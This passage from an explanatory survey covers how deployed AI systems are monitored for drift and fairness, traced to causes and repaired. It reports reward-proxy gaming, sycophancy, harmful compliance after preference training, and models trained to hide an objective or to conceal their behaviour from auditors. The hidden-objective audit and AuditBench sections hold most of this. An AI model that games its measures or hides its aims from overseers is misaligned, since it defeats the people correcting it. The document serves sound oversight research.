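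The table shows what happened to the main gaps over the following ten years.

| Gap | Original model | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its initial size |
| Death, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, though accuracy improved in both groups |
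| Readmission, accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, so it ended up larger than in the original model |

The paper is inconsistent about the third row. According to the results section, updating had no detectable effect on this gap, with p-values of 0.73 to 0.75, but according to the discussion, it eased some of the drift. The statistical test supports the results section.

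In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened while the calibration gap narrowed. A team monitoring the calibration gap would have reported that the model was becoming fairer. But that gap narrowed only because the model's risk estimates for men got worse, while those for women stayed about as good as before. A monitor should therefore plot each group's figure as well as the difference between them.

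Updating then reopened the gap, because it improved the estimates for men more than those for women. About 91% of the operations in the study were on men. A simplified example shows how a correction for the whole population can have this effect. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for 900 men and 100 women, and the true rates are 8% and 10% respectively. Of the 1,000 patients, 82 will have the complication, so recalibration lowers every prediction to 8.2%. The error falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2 for men but rises from zero to 1.8 for women. The average error falls by four-fifths, so the update would look like a success if only overall calibration were monitored.

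Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration, but it then identified a smaller share than in 2013 of the patients who were later readmitted.

Davis and colleagues studied all kinds of drift together. Over the decade, the share of women among surgical patients rose from 7.6% to 11.5% and a pandemic disrupted hospitals, and they did not try to separate such changes from changes in how staff recorded care. The study is strong evidence that fairness can change after release, but we cannot tell from it how much of the change came from data collection. Since all the updates were recalibrations, it also provides little evidence about full retraining, which can alter a model much more.

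The researchers call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance cut-off of 0.01. Small groups remained a problem even with 1.7 million operations. The initial test set contained only about 2,600 operations on women and probably fewer than 30 deaths among them. The margin on the estimated gap in the share of deaths the model flagged ran from 22.5 points in one direction to 21.5 in the other. The team could not analyse gaps at all for patients who were neither Black nor White.

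### Monitors that come with a guarantee

Computer scientists who verify software have developed another approach, called runtime monitoring. The monitor is a small program that tracks a system's decisions one at a time and updates its assessment of the system after each. It does not need access to the model, so an outside body could in principle run one.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lets users write a fairness requirement almost as they would in mathematics. One standard requirement, equalized odds, applies to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It requires that among people who did reoffend, the chance of a high-risk score be nearly the same for each group, and likewise among people who did not. In FairMon, a single line of code compares the two groups' false alarm rates and issues a warning if they differ by more than a chosen amount.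 A similar line checks the people who did reoffend. On the real COMPAS data, that second check takes 13 lines, down from 30 in an older version.

The shorter code reduces mistakes in writing the requirement, but like error monitors, the COMPAS check still depends on outcomes, which in this case can take up to two years to observe.

A monitor that runs continuously also has to account for repeated checks. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. With a pointwise guarantee at the 95% level, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any given moment. With a uniform guarantee, there is at least a 95% chance that the interval contains the true gap at every moment of the run. The difference matters to anyone who would act on the first alarm, because a pointwise monitor that runs indefinitely is practically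 certain to give a wrong interval at some point.

For the difference between two groups' rates, their method pairs one case from each group. After t pairs, the pointwise margin is

ε = √( (2/t) · ln(2/δ) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 200 second-language customers a month there are 200 pairs, and for δ = 0.05 the margin after one month is 19 points, against 6 in the conventional calculation. The method pays for a guarantee that holds whatever the true rates are, and it leaves most of the larger group's cases unused. By the paper's formulas, getting the margin down to 5 points takes about 2,950 pairs for the pointwise version and about 15,300 for the uniform one. At 200 pairs a month, that is 15 months or more than six years. A platform with thousands of decisions an hour could afford such rigour, but a hospital could not.

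Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated bank loans and college admissions. It updated its verdict in 13 to 54 millionths of a second, and its estimates centred on the true values. The results were much worse when the monitor could observe only part of the system's state. In a version of the loan example with hidden states, one measure of fairness needed about 4 billion observations to guarantee a margin of error of 0.1, and another needed about a trillion. The raw estimate had nearly settled long before that, but the guarantee took longer because it relied on a very cautious assumption about how long the system's past states keep affecting its behaviour.

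All of these guarantees assume that the system's probabilities stay fixed, and retraining breaks that assumption. The monitor's estimate then averages old and new behaviour. Suppose a lender treats two groups equally for 10,000 decisions, and an update then puts one group 10 points behind. After another 1,000 decisions, the gap over the whole record is only 0.9 points. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) uses coin tosses to distinguish two kinds of fairness. One is the average of all tosses so far, and the other is the bias of the coin now in use. The second is usually more urgent for a system that learns from its own data. FairMon can calculate its measures over a recent period only, but a shorter period contains fewer cases, so the margin of error is wider.

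Cano and colleagues also show that no monitor can guarantee anything about long-run fairness without some assumption about how the system changes. Their proof uses a coin that lands tails until some unknown toss and heads from then on. Before the switch, it looks the same as a coin that will always land tails, so a monitor cannot distinguish the two, however long it watches.

One such assumption is that the effect of each event is known. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, consider a bank that lends to eligible people in two groups with equal probability. If one group is poorer and defaults more often, the defaults lower its credit scores and widen the gap between the groups, even though the policy seems fair. Their monitor tracks changes in this gap. It requires the effect of each event as an input, for example that a default lowers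 the borrower's score by one point and so lowers the average of a group of N people by 1/N. It doesn't require the bank's lending policy, which may change through retraining. In simulations of lending and of the allocation of inspectors, the monitor produced tight estimates.

The monitor can handle a change in the model but not a change in how the data are scored, because it relies on a rule for the effect of each event. If the credit bureau began to deduct two points for a default and nobody updated the rule, the error in the monitor's estimate would grow with every default.

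### Rules enforced while the system runs

Unlike a monitor, which only warns, an enforcer (also called a shield) can change a decision before it takes effect. Cano and colleagues describe the simplest form using coin tosses. The enforcer forces the next toss to be heads whenever the share of heads so far is at or below the target, and tails whenever it is above. For a lender, this would keep the approval rate very close to the target, but whether somebody got a loan would depend on who had applied just before.

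More careful designs try to intervene as seldom as possible. One earlier shield guarantees that a sequence of decisions is fair at set intervals. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) relaxes this to a high probability in the short term and adds a guarantee about the long run. Some shields also need precise probabilities for the system's inputs and decisions, a limitation that Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge in their own earlier work, and drift would make those probabilities out of date.

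Many requirements apply to each individual case rather than to an average. A care robot, for example, should stop an exercise session whenever the patient is in pain. Engineers write such requirements as SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a default and a list of exceptions, and later exceptions override earlier ones. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine of these rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. In one rule, if the patient is not exercising, the robot by default shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done fewer repetitions than planned, the robot offers encouragement instead. If it has already offered encouragement, it asks what the patient would like to do. If the exercises have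 caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Their enforcement software runs outside the robot's own control program. It reads the current conditions, works out which rule applies and sends the robot the matching instruction. The team generated 750 random combinations of conditions and compared the software's instruction with the one the rules prescribed. The two matched every time, and the instruction took 76 milliseconds on average to arrive. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still small for rule sets of realistic size. The team also showed one rule working on a real humanoid robot, though without the one-minute delay, because that prototype cannot yet handle timing.

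This arrangement suits a system that keeps learning because the rules are not part of the model, so retraining can change what the robot tries to do but not the rules. However, the perfect score does not show that the software can detect from a camera or a smartwatch whether a patient is in difficulty, because the researchers fed it the conditions directly. If an update to the watch made it report lower heart rates, the software could apply every rule correctly to the wrong data and fail to call the nurse.

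The perfect score also doesn't show that the rules are the right ones. Four researchers who had published on such rules reviewed them, but no patients or nurses did. Even these four disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while another considered it simply a legal requirement.

An enforcer can hide drift as well as contain it. Suppose a retrained model proposes sharing data without consent in 5% of cases, up from 1%, and the enforcer blocks every attempt. Patients notice nothing, and a monitor of the robot's final actions reports perfect compliance. A team that logs the enforcer's interventions would see blocked actions rise fivefold before the drift affected a situation that no rule covers.

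### Legal duties and current practice

Laws can make it possible for people outside a company to monitor its systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to submit statements of reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database, including whether software made them. Baumeister and colleagues connected FairMon to this database and examined Google Play's decisions for December 2025. More than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content were automatic throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80%, except at weekends, when it approached 100%.

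The weekend pattern suggests that German-speaking moderators worked from Monday to Friday. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that a shortage of fluent moderators may cause such differences between languages, and that the quality of decisions may vary with the language and the day. The data cannot confirm this, because they record how the platform made each decision, not whether it was right. Outsiders can learn even this much only because the law obliges the company to collect the data.

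Baumeister and colleagues believe runtime monitoring can help provide the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. A warning on a screen is oversight only if somebody has the authority and time to respond to it. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 deals with continuous monitoring by federal agencies.

Companies that want to comply may find the standards confusing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the international standards it examined define "AI system" differently from the AI Act. NIST, the US standards agency, published the report in March 2026. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, in which about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part.

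Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure, that they lacked trusted standards and tools, and that nobody had settled how to set a baseline or how large a deviation should trigger a review. Correct answers to compare with a system's outputs were scarce. Participants also asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to detect drift when monitoring results quickly lead to changes in the system. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

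Some of the problems resemble ones that affect training data. A participant pointed out that most users will ignore a pop-up survey and that unhappy users are more likely to answer. Monitoring based on such surveys has the same selection bias as the rating button. Other participants described employees who use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot monitor.

Participants also repeatedly raised incentives. Comprehensive monitoring costs money, companies have little reason to publish their incidents, and getting a field study through an organisation's compliance process can take months. One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's internal compliance monitoring. Another said that many organisations do not check whether people who adapt their models break the terms of service, even by generating child sexual abuse material.

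The NIST report collects views, so it doesn't show how common any of these problems is. It focuses mainly on generative AI, where monitoring is newer than in banking or medicine. Still, its findings agree with what engineers told Lu and colleagues in 2021. They already wanted continuous checks on ethical requirements but had little guidance on how to carry them out.

### When the measure becomes the target

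Some requirements have no good measure. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that little is known about how organisations can measure effects on people's well-being. Conversation logs don't record what happens to users afterwards, and harm may be spread so thinly over thousands of people that it would not appear in any one person's record. Privacy is difficult to monitor because checking whether a system protects users' privacy may mean reading their private conversations. Teams can look at summaries instead, but coarser summaries reveal less about problems in small groups.

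Teams then fall back on proxies, which are easy to measure and usually correlate with what they care about. Workshop participants named two dangers. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful. For example, a company that keeps excellent records of response times but none of customers' later regrets will tend to monitor response times. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

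Retraining makes the second danger worse because it can optimise a proxy much faster than people could. Suppose a company measures its assistant's honesty by the share of replies that mention uncertainty. At first the share is informative, since the assistant expresses doubt mainly when it lacks information. A few updates after the company adds the measure to the reward signal, nearly every reply ends with "I may be wrong", including the correct ones, and customers learn to skip the sentence. The honesty score rises sharply, even though the sentence no longer indicates when the assistant lacks information. The user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

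A fairness measure can fail in the same way. If a lender trains its model to equalise approval rates, the model can meet the target by approving people in the disadvantaged group almost at random. More of the new borrowers then default, and reliable applicants in that group gain no advantage over the others. The lender could detect the problem by checking the accuracy of decisions within each group, as long as it had not made that accuracy a target too.

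This is a reason to keep some measures out of training. A team might score a random sample of conversations by hand each month and never use the scores as a reward or to choose between versions. This separation is hard to maintain because if the scores get worse, the team will naturally change the model until they improve, and after enough rounds the scores will have influenced the model as surely as a reward would. Regularly replacing the sample and occasionally changing the questions slows this down, but every change to the questions makes the scores harder to compare with those from earlier months.

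### Who may revise a requirement

Ethical requirements sometimes have to change. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the limits set by law and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. In its example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules. But how much it may disturb wildlife and how detailed its pictures of a nearby village may be depend on the season, the purpose and the feelings of the villagers, who may disagree.

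The paper argues that engineers cannot settle such questions before release. It proposes that designers write "ethical meta-requirements", which specify how a system learns about people's preferences, detects conflicts between them and revises its behaviour, all within the hard limits. The system would negotiate between the people affected. This position paper presents no working system, and it notes that existing automated negotiation methods deal mostly with prices and resources.

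The proposal is right that a fixed list of rules will go out of date, but if a system learns what people find acceptable from their reactions, drift in data collection can change its ethical standard too. The villagers who complain may be the ones who own smartphones. A redesigned complaint form could make the village seem more tolerant of cameras, and the drone would start to take closer pictures even though nobody had changed their mind. The monitor would not detect the problem, because it would be comparing the drone's behaviour with the new standard. A chatbot that took its limit on flattery from user ratings would have the same fault.

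In De Sanctis and colleagues' system, experts write the rules, and an administrator can load a new set while the robot is running. People therefore still decide the rules, although the paper does not settle which people should have a say. A patient might reasonably want to choose how much encouragement the robot gives, but the rule on sharing medical data with strangers should not depend on one patient's settings or a programmer's convenience.

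A revised requirement, like a new labelling guide, can change a monitor's figures sharply even when the system's behaviour stays the same. Scoring the same old cases under both versions shows how much of the change comes from the revision. The operator should also record who approved the revision and why, since a team under pressure can remove an alarm by raising the threshold instead of repairing the model.

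## Tracing a new behaviour to its cause and responding

A monitor can show that a system behaves differently, but a team needs to know why before it can choose a repair. Suppose a support assistant escalated 30% of messages to supervisors last month and escalates 50% now. A quick test is to run the new version on last month's stored messages, with last month's documents and instructions. If it escalates 50% of those as well, retraining has changed the model. If it escalates 30%, the model is probably not the cause, and the team should check the incoming messages, their recorded fields and the documents the assistant looks up.

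### Comparing versions

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also released versions from intermediate stages of training. The researchers compared the versions just before and just after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and one as rejected. They took 120 harmful requests from real conversations, each with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Each version answered every request 100 times, and another model scored the answers. The later version complied much more often, but both versions refused when the requests had no formatting instruction.

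The researchers already knew which stage of training had introduced the behaviour and which requests triggered it. To find the responsible data, they measured how the model's internal activity differed between a refusal and a compliant answer. They then ranked the 378,000 DPO training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched this measured difference. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused.

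Such a ranking only identifies pairs that may have caused the behaviour. To test them, the researchers repeated the DPO stage from the earlier version without the top 30,000 pairs. The rate of harmful answers was 63% lower than after the same training on all the data. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by an AI judge or a more expensive mathematical method worked less well, although both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number. Once the researchers had built the ranking, it cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 and $500 for the alternatives.

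A comparison on chosen prompts can reveal only the differences somebody thought to look for. "Model diffing" is a search for unexpected ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to programmers reviewing only the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Some methods compare the models' internal features, while others have a language model read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method of the second type performed about as well as one using internal features, so teams without access to a model's internals can also attempt model diffing. When OpenAI traced the goblins, it had its coding agent Codex compare training outputs with and without creature words, according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt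 Us*.

### Dividing a decline among several changes

Often several things change at once. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide a change in performance among these changes. In an invented example, a model's error rate rises from 10% to 20% after the mix of messages and the labels both change. The rate would have been 12% with only the new mix and 14% with only the new labels.

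The new mix adds 2 points if it comes first (10% to 12%) and 6 if it comes second (14% to 20%), so its share is the average, 4 points. The new labels add 4 points if they come first and 8 if they come second, so their share is 6. The two shares add up to the full 10 points. In general, the share of a shift d is

Attr(d) = average over all orders of [ error with d and the shifts before it − error with only the shifts before it ]

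A team never observes the model with only one of the changes, so it has to estimate those error rates by reweighting old cases. If refund messages went from 20% to 35% of the total, each old refund message counts 1.75 times. This works only if the old data contains every kind of case found in the new data. When the Boston hospital replaced its record system, the new heart-rate column had no earlier values, so reweighting could not have handled this case, which is one of the clearest examples of collection drift.

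Zhang and colleagues tried the method on intensive-care records. They trained a model to predict death at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known difference. The model's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining improved performance in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining on the few Southern patients or on both groups together.

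The case shows that the result can guide a repair, but not that 29.5% is right, because nobody knows the true share due to age. The method also requires a correct diagram of which variables influence which, with every variable observed. The same rise in error can come from a change in the inputs or a change in the outcomes, and in general the data alone cannot show which caused the other. The method cannot separate world drift from collection drift without extra information. If the labels for a given message have changed, it will show a shift in P(Y|X) whether the company's refund policy changed or its annotators misread a guide.

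### Persona vectors

The methods so far start from a change that has already happened. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), can also help to predict how new training data will shift a language model's character. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to find the pattern that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. Starting from a description of the trait, software collects answers that display it and answers that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

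v = mean a(answers with the trait) − mean a(answers without it)

Adding v to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting v weakens it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original work identified vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control changes in character after fine-tuning.

To check a training example, a team compares the answer y in the data with the answer y′ that the current model would give to the same prompt x:

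score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

The dot product measures how far the difference points in the direction of the trait. A flattering answer scores high if the model would have answered candidly, and near zero if the model would have flattered the user anyway. A team could average the scores in each new batch before training on it. If the sycophancy score rose suddenly after the rating button was redesigned, that would be a reason to hold the batch back.

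Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested this score independently. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad (extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in maths). They ranked the examples by several methods and retrained without the highest-ranked ones, which substantially reduced the unwanted trait in every setting. The persona-vector score worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, as the medical advice did. It was less reliable when they differed greatly, for instance when mistakes in maths made a model more malicious in conversation.

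Kowal and colleagues' own method also accounts for how an example would change the model's parameters. It was more reliable in such cases but took 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the persona-vector score. A cruder version, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57 seconds but sometimes failed completely on the maths data.

The crude version did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the whole dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, which is a small improvement in absolute terms.

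A persona vector measures only the trait it was built for, so a vector for sycophancy would probably not have detected the goblins. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure for building a vector fails for some traits, though the researchers could sometimes use a vector from a related model instead. Sycophancy may also not be a single trait. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), examples of it fell into two clusters, and detectors trained on one did poorly on the other. A batch could therefore get a low sycophancy score and still teach a model the kind of sycophancy that the vector doesn't measure.

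Even when the score is high, the new data may have strengthened a trait that the model already had rather than created it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in a model's first stage of training and still work after the later stages. If the trait was already there, it is harder to attribute it to particular examples in the new data.

### Searching for a hidden objective

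Sometimes a team suspects that training has gone wrong but doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find the problem in that situation. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

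The successful teams found the answer using techniques that included searching the training data, analysing the model's internal features, and holding conversations designed to expose the model. The comparison between teams cannot show how much the data contributed, because the fourth team had neither the data nor the parameters. Four teams are also too few to rule out differences in skill or luck.

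Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental ones. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, reports that such models often reveal their behaviour when an auditor asks about it, so the models in the collection were trained not to. It also cites a finding that simple techniques can reveal what some of these models were trained on. A company investigating its own system has one advantage over the teams in the 2025 exercise because it can compare the model with an earlier version that behaved properly.

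### Retrain, alert or roll back

Retraining a model on new data repairs it if the change is real, but teaches it the fault if the data collection is faulty. Most research on drift nevertheless considers only retraining. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that also includes alerting a person and restoring the old model.

With the standard settings, the software retrains the model only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the cases in the planned training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. If the detector raises an alarm but the other two conditions are not both met, the software alerts staff, keeps the current model and monitors it more closely.

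A retrained model then goes through a canary release in two stages. It handles one case in five until 300 of those cases have labels, and then every case until another 600 have labels. The old model stays available throughout, and the software switches back to it if the new model's accuracy is more than 3 points lower, if the new model does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupt. The corruption check doesn't need labels because it looks for fields that have frozen, emptied or moved far from their usual range.

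Passing these checks is not enough for full release. The software also counts the cases that only the new model got right, n₁, and those that only the old model got right, n₀, and requires

(n₁ − n₀) / √(n₁ + n₀) ≥ 1

If there are 40 such cases for the new model and 30 for the old, the result is about 1.2 and the new model replaces the old one. If the counts are 36 and 30, the result is about 0.7 and the old model stays in use.

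After a rollback, the software pauses retraining for a period that depends on the cause. If the data were corrupt, it enters a hard hold of up to 5,000 cases. Nothing can override this hold, but it ends early once 200 cases in a row look clean. If the new model was not good enough, the software enters a soft hold of 1,500 cases, which it can end early if accuracy falls sharply, labels are available and the data are clean.

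A full cycle from the start of the drift takes at least about 6,390 cases when labels arrive 800 cases late, as in the main tests. For a clinic that sees 100 patients a day, that is about two months.

To compare policies, the researchers subtracted the cost of each action from the number of correct predictions:

U = correct predictions − C_r · N_r − C_a · N_a − C_b · N_b

Here N_r, N_a and N_b are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each C is the penalty for one of them, measured in wrong predictions. An alert's penalty is 5% of a retraining's, and a rollback's is 20%. If a retraining counts as 100 wrong predictions, a policy with 10 retrainings, 20 alerts and 5 rollbacks loses 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200 points.

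### How the framework performed

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the framework on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. They compared it with six baselines: doing nothing, retraining on a schedule, retraining at every alarm, sending alerts only, retraining at every alarm with a canary release, and retraining only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost. They had predicted that the framework would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, and would do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupt.

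That prediction failed. When a retraining cost as much as one error, retraining on a schedule or at every alarm had the best score on every stream, or tied for it. The framework beat doing nothing, scheduled retraining and retraining at every alarm all at once on only four streams, and only within these ranges:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity data with a temporary fault, then a real change | 41 to 1,013 |
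| Forest-cover data | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest-cover data with gradually increasing label noise | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity data with an abrupt reversal of the labels | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, the losses from the framework's caution exceed the savings from avoided retraining, and above it, doing nothing is better. The four streams come from only two original datasets, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Nobody has measured whether real systems fall within these ranges. A hospital would probably weight each error heavily, which makes retraining a small burden by comparison and favours the simpler policies.

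The framework most clearly disappointed on a stream designed to show the value of rollback. The researchers took flight data and introduced a subtle fault that changed the units of some values and deleted others. As they intended, the corruption check caught only 0.5% of the affected cases, so the canary release had to catch the rest. The framework rolled back about nine times per run, on a stream of about 539,000 cases. But it finished 25,819 points behind the policy that retrained at every alarm, and lost to it in all 30 runs. It beat doing nothing by 9,777 points.

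The paper gives two reasons for poor results on the flight data. The framework waits for labels and then trains on fewer examples, roughly 2,000 instead of 2,700, and the type of model used in the tests needs a lot of examples on these data. The fault's permanence probably mattered too, because a model that had learned the altered units suited the data that kept arriving. A temporary fault would be a fairer test of rollback, because a model that had learned it would be wrong again after the repair. On the stream with a temporary fault, the framework narrowly beat the policy of retraining at every alarm, even at the lowest cost, but the result reversed when the test was repeated with another type of model.

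The canary release often made results worse. When the score penalised a retraining as much as one error, switching off the canary release, and with it all rollbacks, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The canary was rejecting many new models that would have been better than the old ones. However, the score weights all errors equally. A canary that slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worthwhile if it occasionally stops a chatbot from encouraging someone to take drugs.

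The framework had some advantages that the score doesn't capture. On the five streams with artificial changes, it retrained an eighth to a third as often before the change as the policy that retrained at every alarm. The test of the two kinds of hold was inconclusive at first because the situation it was meant to examine never arose. The researchers then built a new stream in which a real change followed soon after a fault. In all 30 runs, a version with a single fixed hold was still locked when the change arrived. The full framework had resumed in time and was 4.5 percentage points more accurate. This result shows that the design can help, but it doesn't show how often it would.

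None of these tests covers faulty labels, and the framework would probably make the problem they cause worse. In the earlier example of the misread escalation guide, the old model's measured accuracy fell to 80%, so the detector would raise an alarm and the loss would be well above 5 points. With plenty of labels, the software would retrain, and the new model would easily beat the old one in the canary release because the same annotators would label those cases too. The faulty model would pass every safeguard, although relabelling some old cases before retraining would still expose the problem.

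### Why a rollback can fail

A model restored by a rollback may no longer fit current conditions. If a company rolls back a fraud filter because its latest version treats one group unfairly, it also loses whatever that version had learned about new kinds of fraud. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that in credit or healthcare an automatic rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining, and they recommend keeping a person involved. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes falling back instead on simple rules, stored answers or a more basic model.

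A model's behaviour also depends on the rest of the system. Alenezi represents a system's configuration as

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

where k is the code, d the data, f the rules that turn raw data into the model's inputs, θ the model, p its instructions and e the computing environment. Restoring θ alone does not restore the old behaviour if another part has changed. Suppose a clinic switched its weight field from kilograms to pounds and retrained its model. If it now brings back the old model but not the old field, a patient who weighs 70 kg will appear to weigh 154. The team has to restore the matching pipeline or convert the values. Some parts may be impossible to restore, for instance if an outside supplier no longer offers its data in the earlier form.

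A rollback does not delete the faulty version's answers or users' reactions to them. These may still be in the archive and be used in the next round of training, much as goblins turned up in the training data for a later OpenAI model. Even a canary release that serves 20% of users for a day leaves a day's worth of examples. If the pipeline tags each example with the model version that produced it, the team can exclude the faulty version's examples. Otherwise it will have to search for them by content, which is difficult for something like flattery.

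### Choosing a remedy

Adding an instruction is usually the fastest remedy. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions on the night it recognised the sycophancy problem, while the rollback took about a day. But an instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the behaviour may return when the model runs without it. Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs has the same limitation. Both are best used to reduce harm while the team looks for the cause.

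If a faulty reward caused the behaviour, the team has to correct the reward first. Otherwise the next round of training will produce the behaviour again, however carefully the team cleans the data. The correction takes time to work because it affects the model only through further training. Cursor could make such a change quickly because it retrains every few hours. A company that retrains once a year would probably have to roll back the model in the meantime.

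If the fault is in the examples, the team can remove or correct them. Goodfire compared three ways of changing the preference data behind OLMo 2's harmful answers, retraining the model from the same starting point each time.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in maths or following instructions |
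| Keep those pairs but swap "accepted" and "rejected" | 78% | Small loss in maths |
| Remove the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No loss in maths |

Swapping the labels works better than removing the pairs if the labels are wrong, but it does more damage if they are right. One of the highest-ranked pairs involved a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and many people would think the answer containing the poem deserved to win. The third remedy, which depended on knowing which model had written each answer, did better than the others, but its lead is hard to interpret because it may have removed much more data. Discarding a whole dataset would be simpler, but Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes two widely used preference datasets that improved models' general performance while weakening their refusals, so developers have a reason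 to repair such data instead.

Other researchers had much less success with filtering. In the 2026 study *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as bold type, balanced "on the one hand" answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they used several methods to find the 10% or 25% of examples most responsible for it, removed them and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the examples did not make the model tell users that their feelings are valid any less often. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce bold type either.

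Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that fine-tuning only brought the character out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits, which supports this explanation. Their experiment was small, and the partly trained model had already seen similar material, so filtering may work better elsewhere. When they repeated part of the experiment with an earlier version of the model, filtering was somewhat more effective.

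The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could reliably change by filtering, and Goodfire's case also involved refusals. Filtering also worked when Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate only to 13.9%. Filtering with a method based on the model's activations caught about two-thirds of the risky examples and lowered the rate to 6.1%. Filtering with an AI judge caught 97% of them, and filtering by source label caught them all. Both lowered the rate to zero.

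Collection drift that arrives as a distinct batch, for example from a new supplier or a contractor's new annotators, is more like the financial test than bold type. For this kind of drift, a good record of where each example came from may be more useful than a sophisticated method of analysis. If the behaviour comes from the whole mixture of data, the team won't find a batch to remove, however good its records are, and may have to train the model directly towards the behaviour it wants.

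After any of these repairs, the team should test more than the behaviour it set out to fix. In one of Rosser and Lee's experiments, retraining on filtered data went badly, and the model hardly learned to act as an assistant. Filtering seemed to have worked because the model no longer brought up ethical theories.
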